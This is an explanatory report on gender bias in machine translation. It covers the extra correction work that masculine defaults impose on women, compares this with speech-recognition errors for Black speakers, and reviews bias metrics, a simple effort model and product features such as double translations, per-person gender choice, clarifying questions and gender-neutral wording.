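There is more research on how people respond to unequal service in speech recognition, where systems have made nearly twice as many errors with Black Americans as with white Americans. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied how these errors affect African American users. Shelby and colleagues quote several participants. One said they changed how they talked to get a clear response. Another objected to having to "change how I speak and who I am" to use the technology. In a third case, the system conveyed the opposite of what the speaker meant, and someone else lost a lot of time as a result.

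According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), recordings also show that speakers of African American English adjust the speed and pitch of their speech depending on whether they are talking to a person or a device.

Some of this probably carries over to machine translation, where a woman may add "as a woman" to her English sentence or ask a chatbot for feminine forms. The translator who corrects her text spends time on an error that wasn't about them, as does the person who received the garbled message.

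The two cases differ in several ways, though. People who dictate a message in their own language can usually see at once that the words are wrong, while a woman with little Spanish may never notice the masculine *amigo*. Speech recognition fails because of how someone talks, whatever the subject, so a Black speaker can have trouble dictating a shopping list that a woman could translate without any disadvantage. A garbled command may also leave a device useless, whereas a translation with masculine endings is still good enough for many purposes. These differences make women less likely to abandon MT than Black speakers are to abandon voice assistants.

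The analogy is also stronger for users who adapt to a system than for those who stop using it. People change their speech to keep using a system, and the quotations don't show how many gave up on it.

### Whether women use machine translation less

There appears to be no direct evidence that gender errors lead women to use MT less than men or to abandon it. The closest studies measure trust or the intention to use a tool again, and none of them tests the effect of gender errors, so this remains a hypothesis. The claim that women benefit less from MT when they translate texts about themselves is much better supported, because it depends only on their having to do extra correction work.

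To test whether masculine defaults make women use MT less, researchers could recruit women who regularly write about themselves in a foreign language and randomly assign them one of two versions of the same tool. One would use masculine forms by default, and the other would use the forms each woman had asked for. After a few months, researchers could compare how often the two groups still used the tool, and for which texts. Some women might keep using the masculine version to read the news but stop using it for job applications, and a count of users would miss that change. Comparing how often women and men use MT wouldn't answer the question, because women might use it more because of their jobs, or less because more of them know the other language.

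The women with the masculine version could be worse off even if both groups used the tool equally often. The museum researchers concluded that people who didn't speak Spanish often relied on flawed translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they thought the translations were correct. A woman who has to apply for a job in a language she can't write, and can't afford a translator, may also keep using a system she knows gets her gender wrong.

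## Choosing a fair default and reducing the effort

If a system shows only one translation of an ambiguous sentence like "I am a good friend", some users will have to correct it, and the developer's choice of default determines which users.

### The frequency argument

The best defence of the masculine default is that it may cause the fewest corrections overall. Suppose that out of 100 ambiguous texts, 70 need masculine forms and 30 need feminine ones. A masculine default gets 30 wrong, a feminine default gets 70 wrong, and choosing at random gets about 50 wrong. As long as most texts need the masculine, choosing the feminine without further information raises the expected number of errors.

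*How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) applies the same reasoning to job titles. If women hold 60 per cent of the posts in a job and the system always uses the same pronoun for it, "she" is wrong for 40 per cent of the workers and "he" is wrong for 60 per cent, so "she" is the more accurate choice.

The logic is sound, but the premise is less certain than it looks. Women spoke about a third of the sentences in Europarl, but members of the European Parliament are not typical users of machine translation. Counts of masculine words in other texts include plurals for mixed groups. Whether a masculine default reduces effort depends on the share of users' own ambiguous texts that need feminine forms, and nobody appears to have published that figure. If women translate as many texts about themselves as men do, half of those texts need feminine forms and the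 masculine default saves no effort.

The argument for minimising corrections would also favour using the majority gender for each job, with "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, because that would cause even fewer corrections. That is occupational stereotyping, which few developers would want to defend, and current systems don't do it either. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) reports that most systems tested made secretaries masculine in French more than 80 per cent of the time, although women held over 90 per cent of those jobs in France in 2023.

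### The argument from grammar

The second defence is that the masculine is a grammatical convention, not a guess. Spanish, Italian and many other languages traditionally use it for mixed groups and for people whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. On this view, *los ciudadanos* is the correct translation of "the citizens" and doesn't imply that they are men.

Human translators do follow this convention. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) collected European Parliament sentences that don't specify people's gender in English. The existing translations contained many masculine plurals for words like "citizens" and "colleagues".

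The Spanish convention of using the masculine for people in general, or for a person nobody has identified, reasonably justifies *ciudadanos* in a report on pensions, at least for readers who accept the traditional usage. Many don't, and some international institutions, including the European Parliament, recommend neutral wording instead. The convention also doesn't cover the cases that cause most of the trouble. When a woman writes about herself, for example, Spanish grammar doesn't require the masculine *un buen amigo*.

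Neither defence works when the source makes the gender clear. A masculine form for someone the source marks as a woman is an error, whatever the default. If the English is "My mum was born in Mumbai", it doesn't matter how many other people born in Mumbai are men, and a generic masculine can't refer to somebody's mother. The best models in the 2026 Chinese test were nearly as accurate with "she" as with "he", so developers can no longer argue that systems can't reliably use such cues.

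### What an unbiased translator would do

Researchers who want to measure bias in ambiguous sentences need something to compare a system with. An even split between masculine and feminine is the simplest standard. Farkas and Németh reject it because most jobs don't have an even split in real life. They define bias as exaggerating the differences that already exist, and compare Google Translate with an "optimal" translator that always picks the majority gender for each job:

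B = (*E*ₜ − *E*ₒ) / *E*ₒ

*E*ₜ is the percentage of people in the job for whom the system's pronoun is wrong, and *E*ₒ is the same percentage for the optimal translator. In Hungary, 73 per cent of statisticians are women. Google Translate used "he", so its score for this job is (73 − 27) / 27, or about 1.7. A score of 0 means the system did as well as possible.

One study used Google Translate in April 2020 to translate 742 Hungarian sentences like "ő egy orvos" ("he/she is a doctor") into English. It compared the results with the Hungarian census, American labour statistics and a survey in which 1,000 Hungarians rated how masculine or feminine they considered 100 of the jobs. The last two comparisons cover fewer jobs than the first.

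| Standard | Jobs with the wrong pronoun (%) | Female jobs given "he" (%) | Male jobs given "she" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | 35 | 67 | 14 |
| American workforce | 44 | 73 | 22 |
| Hungarian public opinion | 20 | about 50 | 4.5 |

By every standard, the system wrongly used "he" for female jobs far more often than it wrongly used "she" for male ones. The size of the problem depends on which society provides the standard, and it is not obvious which to choose when translating from Hungarian to English. Capitalising the first letter of the sentence or dropping the Hungarian word for "a" could also change the pronoun, so the result for any single job means little.

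Public opinion is a poor standard for fairness, because a translator that matched it perfectly would reproduce every stereotype people hold about jobs and still count as unbiased. Google Translate scored best by this standard. Only 20 per cent of respondents said they had based their ratings on how many men and women do each job, while 47 per cent said they had based them on the physical abilities the job requires.

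Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compare translations with both an even gender split, as an ideal of fairness, and the actual workforce, as a test of realism. They introduced GRAPE, the measure that Murillo and colleagues later applied to Basque, and used it on translations of 9,805 short English texts covering 436 groups of occupations. In French, Google Translate used the masculine about 96 per cent of the time, which was 1.9 times men's share of the jobs. In Greek the figures were about 98 per cent and 1.7 times. Of the six systems tested, a version of Meta's NLLB used the masculine least, but still did so about 80 per cent of the time in both languages.

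Systems this far from both standards fail either one, but the choice between them would matter for a better system. If a translator always used "she" for the job in which 60 per cent of workers are women, Farkas and Németh would give it a perfect score. GRAPE would show feminine forms appearing 67 per cent too often, because under that measure the mix of genders in the translations should match the mix among workers. In the 2025 tests, the systems used the same gender every time for an average of 293 of the 436 groups.

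A translator that varied its use of gendered forms in line with the workforce would look fair in aggregate but still serve women worse. If women hold 30 per cent of the posts in a job and the translator uses feminine forms 30 per cent of the time, it will misgender 70 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men. It will also make 42 errors per 100 people, compared with 30 for a translator that always uses the masculine. A system without further information has to choose each form half the time to have the same error rate for women and men.

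### A simple model of the effort

The options are easier to compare in terms of time. The following model is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. Consider ambiguous sentences that each mention one person, and let

- *q* be the share of sentences that need feminine forms,
- *c* be the time it takes to correct a sentence with the wrong gender, and
- *s* be the time it takes to choose a form when the system offers both.

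In the table, *c* is 24 seconds, the average extra time that professionals spent on the feminine version of an ambiguous Italian sentence from Wikipedia in the 2024 experiment by Savoldi and colleagues. The values of 0.3 for *q* and five seconds for *s* are invented. All times are in seconds per sentence.

| Design | Feminine needed | Masculine needed | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine default | *c* = 24 | 0 | *qc* = 7.2 | *c* = 24 |
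| Random choice | *c*/2 = 12 | *c*/2 = 12 | *c*/2 = 12 | 0 |
| Everyone chooses | *s* = 5 | *s* = 5 | *s* = 5 | 0 |

Random choice removes the gap but raises the average correction time by two-thirds. To prefer it to the masculine default, a developer would have to value a second of a woman's time more than 2.3 seconds of a man's. In general, this threshold is (1 − *q*)/*q*, which equals 1 when half the texts need feminine forms. Random choice would also be frustrating to use. If the system chose again for every sentence, a ten-sentence biography would switch between genders, and every user would have to check all of it.

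Letting everyone choose lowers the average time whenever *s* is less than *qc*, here about seven seconds. It also removes the gap, but partly by giving men work they didn't have before. Over 100 sentences, women's time falls from 12 minutes to two and a half, and men's rises from zero to nearly six. On a site where only one text in ten needs feminine forms, a five-second choice would take more time in total than it saved.

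A developer could avoid this by showing the masculine version with an optional switch to the feminine. Men would ignore the switch, women would spend five seconds on it, and the average would fall to 1.5 seconds. The gap would be five seconds instead of zero, but women would be no worse off than if everybody had to choose. Insisting on equal effort here would only take time away from men.

There are still good reasons to ask everyone. An optional switch keeps the masculine as the normal form and the feminine as the exception. More importantly, it helps only users who notice that they need it, and a woman who can't read Spanish won't notice a wrong masculine form. She can answer, though, if the system asks her in English whether the friend is a woman or a man.

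The seven-second limit is approximate. Adding a hypothetical ten seconds of reading time for each unchanged sentence would reduce *c* to about 17 seconds and the limit to about five. For the sentences from TED talks, which are closer to the way people write about themselves, *c* was about 16 seconds, which puts the limit just under five.

These differences hardly matter if the system asks once per document. With the masculine default, a woman whose biography has ten such sentences spends four minutes correcting them. Answering one question about her gender takes five seconds and fixes all ten. Asking would lower the average time as long as the answer took less than 72 seconds, and an account setting would make even that question unnecessary. Asking once works best for texts about one person. A report that mentions twenty people may need twenty answers, and the user may not know all of them.

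Nobody appears to have measured *s* for any existing product, or timed users with and without a gender choice. Google, Apple and DeepL describe their features without saying how much time these save. The work each feature leaves for users therefore has to be judged from its design.

### Showing both translations

Google introduced double translations in 2018 and later extended them to English-to-Spanish sentences, its most popular language pair. When the system detects a gender-neutral sentence, it produces a feminine and a masculine translation and checks them before showing both.

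According to Google's help page as of June 2026, Google offered both feminine and masculine translations for single words in "several languages" and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, but the page didn't list the languages. The feminine version comes first because the labels are in alphabetical order. This is a sensible way to avoid a default because the order doesn't depend on which form is more common.

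For "I am a good friend", this design removes nearly all the extra work, because a woman and a man both see two translations and copy the right one. It does much less for a biography. When Farkas and Németh wrote their paper in 2020, Google Translate gave both versions only for a sentence entered by itself and chose one pronoun for each sentence in a longer text or an uploaded document. The help page still mentions nothing longer than a sentence. A woman could paste in her biography one sentence at a time, but doing so would use up much of the time saved.

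Sentences with more than one person cause another problem. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, point out that earlier systems offered only an all-masculine and an all-feminine version. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", these are "El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe" and "La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa". If the secretary is a woman and the boss is a man, neither is right, and the user has to pick the feminine version and change *la jefa* to *el jefe* by hand.

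### Choosing for each person

Garg and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, developed a system that lets the user set each person's gender separately. Two people make four combinations and four people make 16, so generating every version in full would soon become impractical. Instead, the model writes a single translation that contains both forms wherever the gender matters:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

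It also links each pair to the English word it depends on. If the user makes the secretary a woman, the words for her switch together to *la secretaria* and *enojada*, and the boss stays masculine. The researchers taught the model these links by training part of its attention mechanism to put its weight on the right English word.

The researchers set two further requirements that affect how much work users have. The system shouldn't offer a choice when the sentence already settles the gender, so "She is a boss" should produce only "Ella es una jefa". The alternatives should also differ only in their gendered words. If the feminine version were worded differently, a woman would have to check the whole sentence again, while a man wouldn't. To avoid guessing someone's gender from a name, the researchers did not treat names as evidence, so users can still be asked to choose a gender for "Maria"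 when the answer is obvious, which takes a moment.

According to Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*, the company's Translate app has had this feature since iOS 17. It works from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese, but not into German or Russian, for which the researchers had also prepared training data. The feature offers no gender-neutral forms, and Apple lists these and the needs of non-binary people among the problems still to solve.

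A sentence about four people requires at most four choices, one per person, rather than one for each combination of genders. Each choice corrects every word that depends on that person. In a woman's biography, how much effort this saves depends on whether the app carries the choice over from one sentence to the next. Apple doesn't address this, and the published method works on single sentences.

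### Asking the user a question

Other tools ask the user what an ambiguous passage means. DeepL's *Clarify*, for example, finds such passages and adjusts the translation based on the user's answers. As of May 2026, it worked only between English and German. According to heise online's *DeepL*, a short news item, the questions cover idioms and technical terms as well as gender, and the feature is for customers of the paid service, DeepL Pro. Freddie Sukprasong, who helped design Clarify, said in an article by DeepL that users had repeatedly raised gender in their feedback.

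A question in the user's own language is the best help for someone who can't check the translation. Answering it takes little time, and men and women get the same question. But DeepL has removed the extra work only for paying users, so people who use it for free still have to make the corrections themselves.

Fairslator, a tool Michal Měchura started as a personal project in 2022, can work with any translation system. It detects ambiguities in the source, prompts the user to clarify them and rewrites the finished translation accordingly. It can also switch between formal and informal forms of address. It handles translations from English into German, French, Czech and Irish.

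In the proceedings of EAMT's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)* (2026), Měchura calls the current version only a proof of concept and announces that it will be rewritten from scratch with support from the University of Vienna. The new version will be open source, and volunteers will be able to add languages. It will process a translation in three steps:

1. It analyses the source and the translation, and works out which words refer to the same person.
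2. It compares them with a catalogue of patterns that indicate an arbitrary choice, then prepares questions and possible rewrites.
3. It changes the translation to match the user's answers.

The second aim of the project is to save professional post-editors repetitive work. An editor who decides that a person in the text is a woman would accept a prepared rewrite with one click instead of changing each word. Translators paid by HTER would earn the same for the click as for typing every correction, and those paid a flat rate would no longer have to do that typing without extra pay.

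These are plans, and the paper reports no test of how much time the tool saves. Měchura also lists features from Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple for changing gender or forms of address, but the pages cited for DeepL and Amazon are about formality, so those two may not let users choose feminine forms.

### Telling a language model what is needed

A woman using a chatbot can add "I'm a woman" to her request. This takes a few seconds, applies to a whole biography and may carry over to the rest of the conversation. The evidence that models use such information is indirect but encouraging, since every system in the Chinese test followed an explicit "female" before a job title.

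This corresponds to the optional switch in the model. Only women have to give the instruction, though it cuts their work from minutes to seconds. It helps only users who already know about the problem.

Dedicated translation services are becoming more like chatbots. Sheets (2026) announced in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* that Google Translate's app would offer alternative translations and an "ask" button for follow-up questions, at first in the United States and India. A user could presumably ask for a feminine version, but the announcement doesn't mention gender, and the button won't alert a woman to a masculine default if she has no reason to ask about it.

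### Avoiding gender in the translation

A gender-neutral translation could remove the work of correcting gender without asking users to specify it. For "I work as a scientist", a system could write "Me dedico a la ciencia" ("I work in science") instead of choosing between *científico* and *científica*. If all users accept the result, none of them has to correct it. That includes non-binary users, whom a choice between masculine and feminine forms leaves out.

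Systems seldom keep a person's gender open unprompted. In the tests by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, fewer than 15 per cent of translations did so on average. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* examined whether language models would do better with instructions. Savoldi and colleagues built a test set called mGeNTE with 1,500 English sentences for each of four target languages (German, Greek, Italian and Spanish). Half of the sentences specify people's gender and should get gendered translations, while the rest leave it unspecified and should get neutral ones.

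Five openly available models from 2024 had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it to match the label. GPT-4o judged the translations, counting one as neutral only if it was neutral about every person mentioned. Its judgments matched human ones 92 per cent of the time.

The models were good at labelling sentences, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94, but much worse at translating them. Often, fewer than half of the sentences they labelled neutral received a neutral translation. Results were weakest for Greek and Italian. Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model tested, did best overall. An analysis of that model found that its "neutral" label influenced wrongly gendered translations about as much as neutral ones, so the label did little to make the wording neutral.

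All the models received the basic rules and four worked examples, but they did best when the prompt also described them as specialists in gender-neutral language and gave them guidelines, such as using collective nouns. Without these additions, Llama 3.3 70B was no better than much smaller models. Even the shortest prompt in the study was far more detailed than what most people type into a chatbot, so a user who only adds "keep it gender-neutral" could expect worse results from the same models. Newer models may well need less help, but the published results don't cover them.

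A system that is only sometimes neutral leaves the correction work unequally divided. Suppose it writes neutral translations half the time (an invented figure) and masculine ones otherwise. In the model above, a woman's corrections would fall from 24 seconds per sentence to 12 and a man's would stay at zero, so the gap would be half as large.

Neutral wording works especially well for people in general, such as citizens or pensioners, where the grammatical argument for using the masculine is also strongest. Spanish translators can write *las personas pensionistas* ("pensioned people") or *quienes reciben pensiones* ("those who receive pensions") for "pensioners" without losing any meaning. But there is rarely one obvious neutral wording. When three professionals each rewrote the same translations in neutral wording for mGeNTE, all three chose identical wording in only 9 to 15 per cent of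 cases, depending on the language. An editor may therefore want to change a neutral translation that contains no mistake.

Choosing a default is harder for a biography, because many people want their gender to show. A woman who wants to call herself a *científica* has to change one letter if the translation is "Trabajo como científico", but she has to rewrite the sentence if it is the gender-neutral "Me dedico a la ciencia". A man who prefers *científico* also has to rewrite the neutral version.
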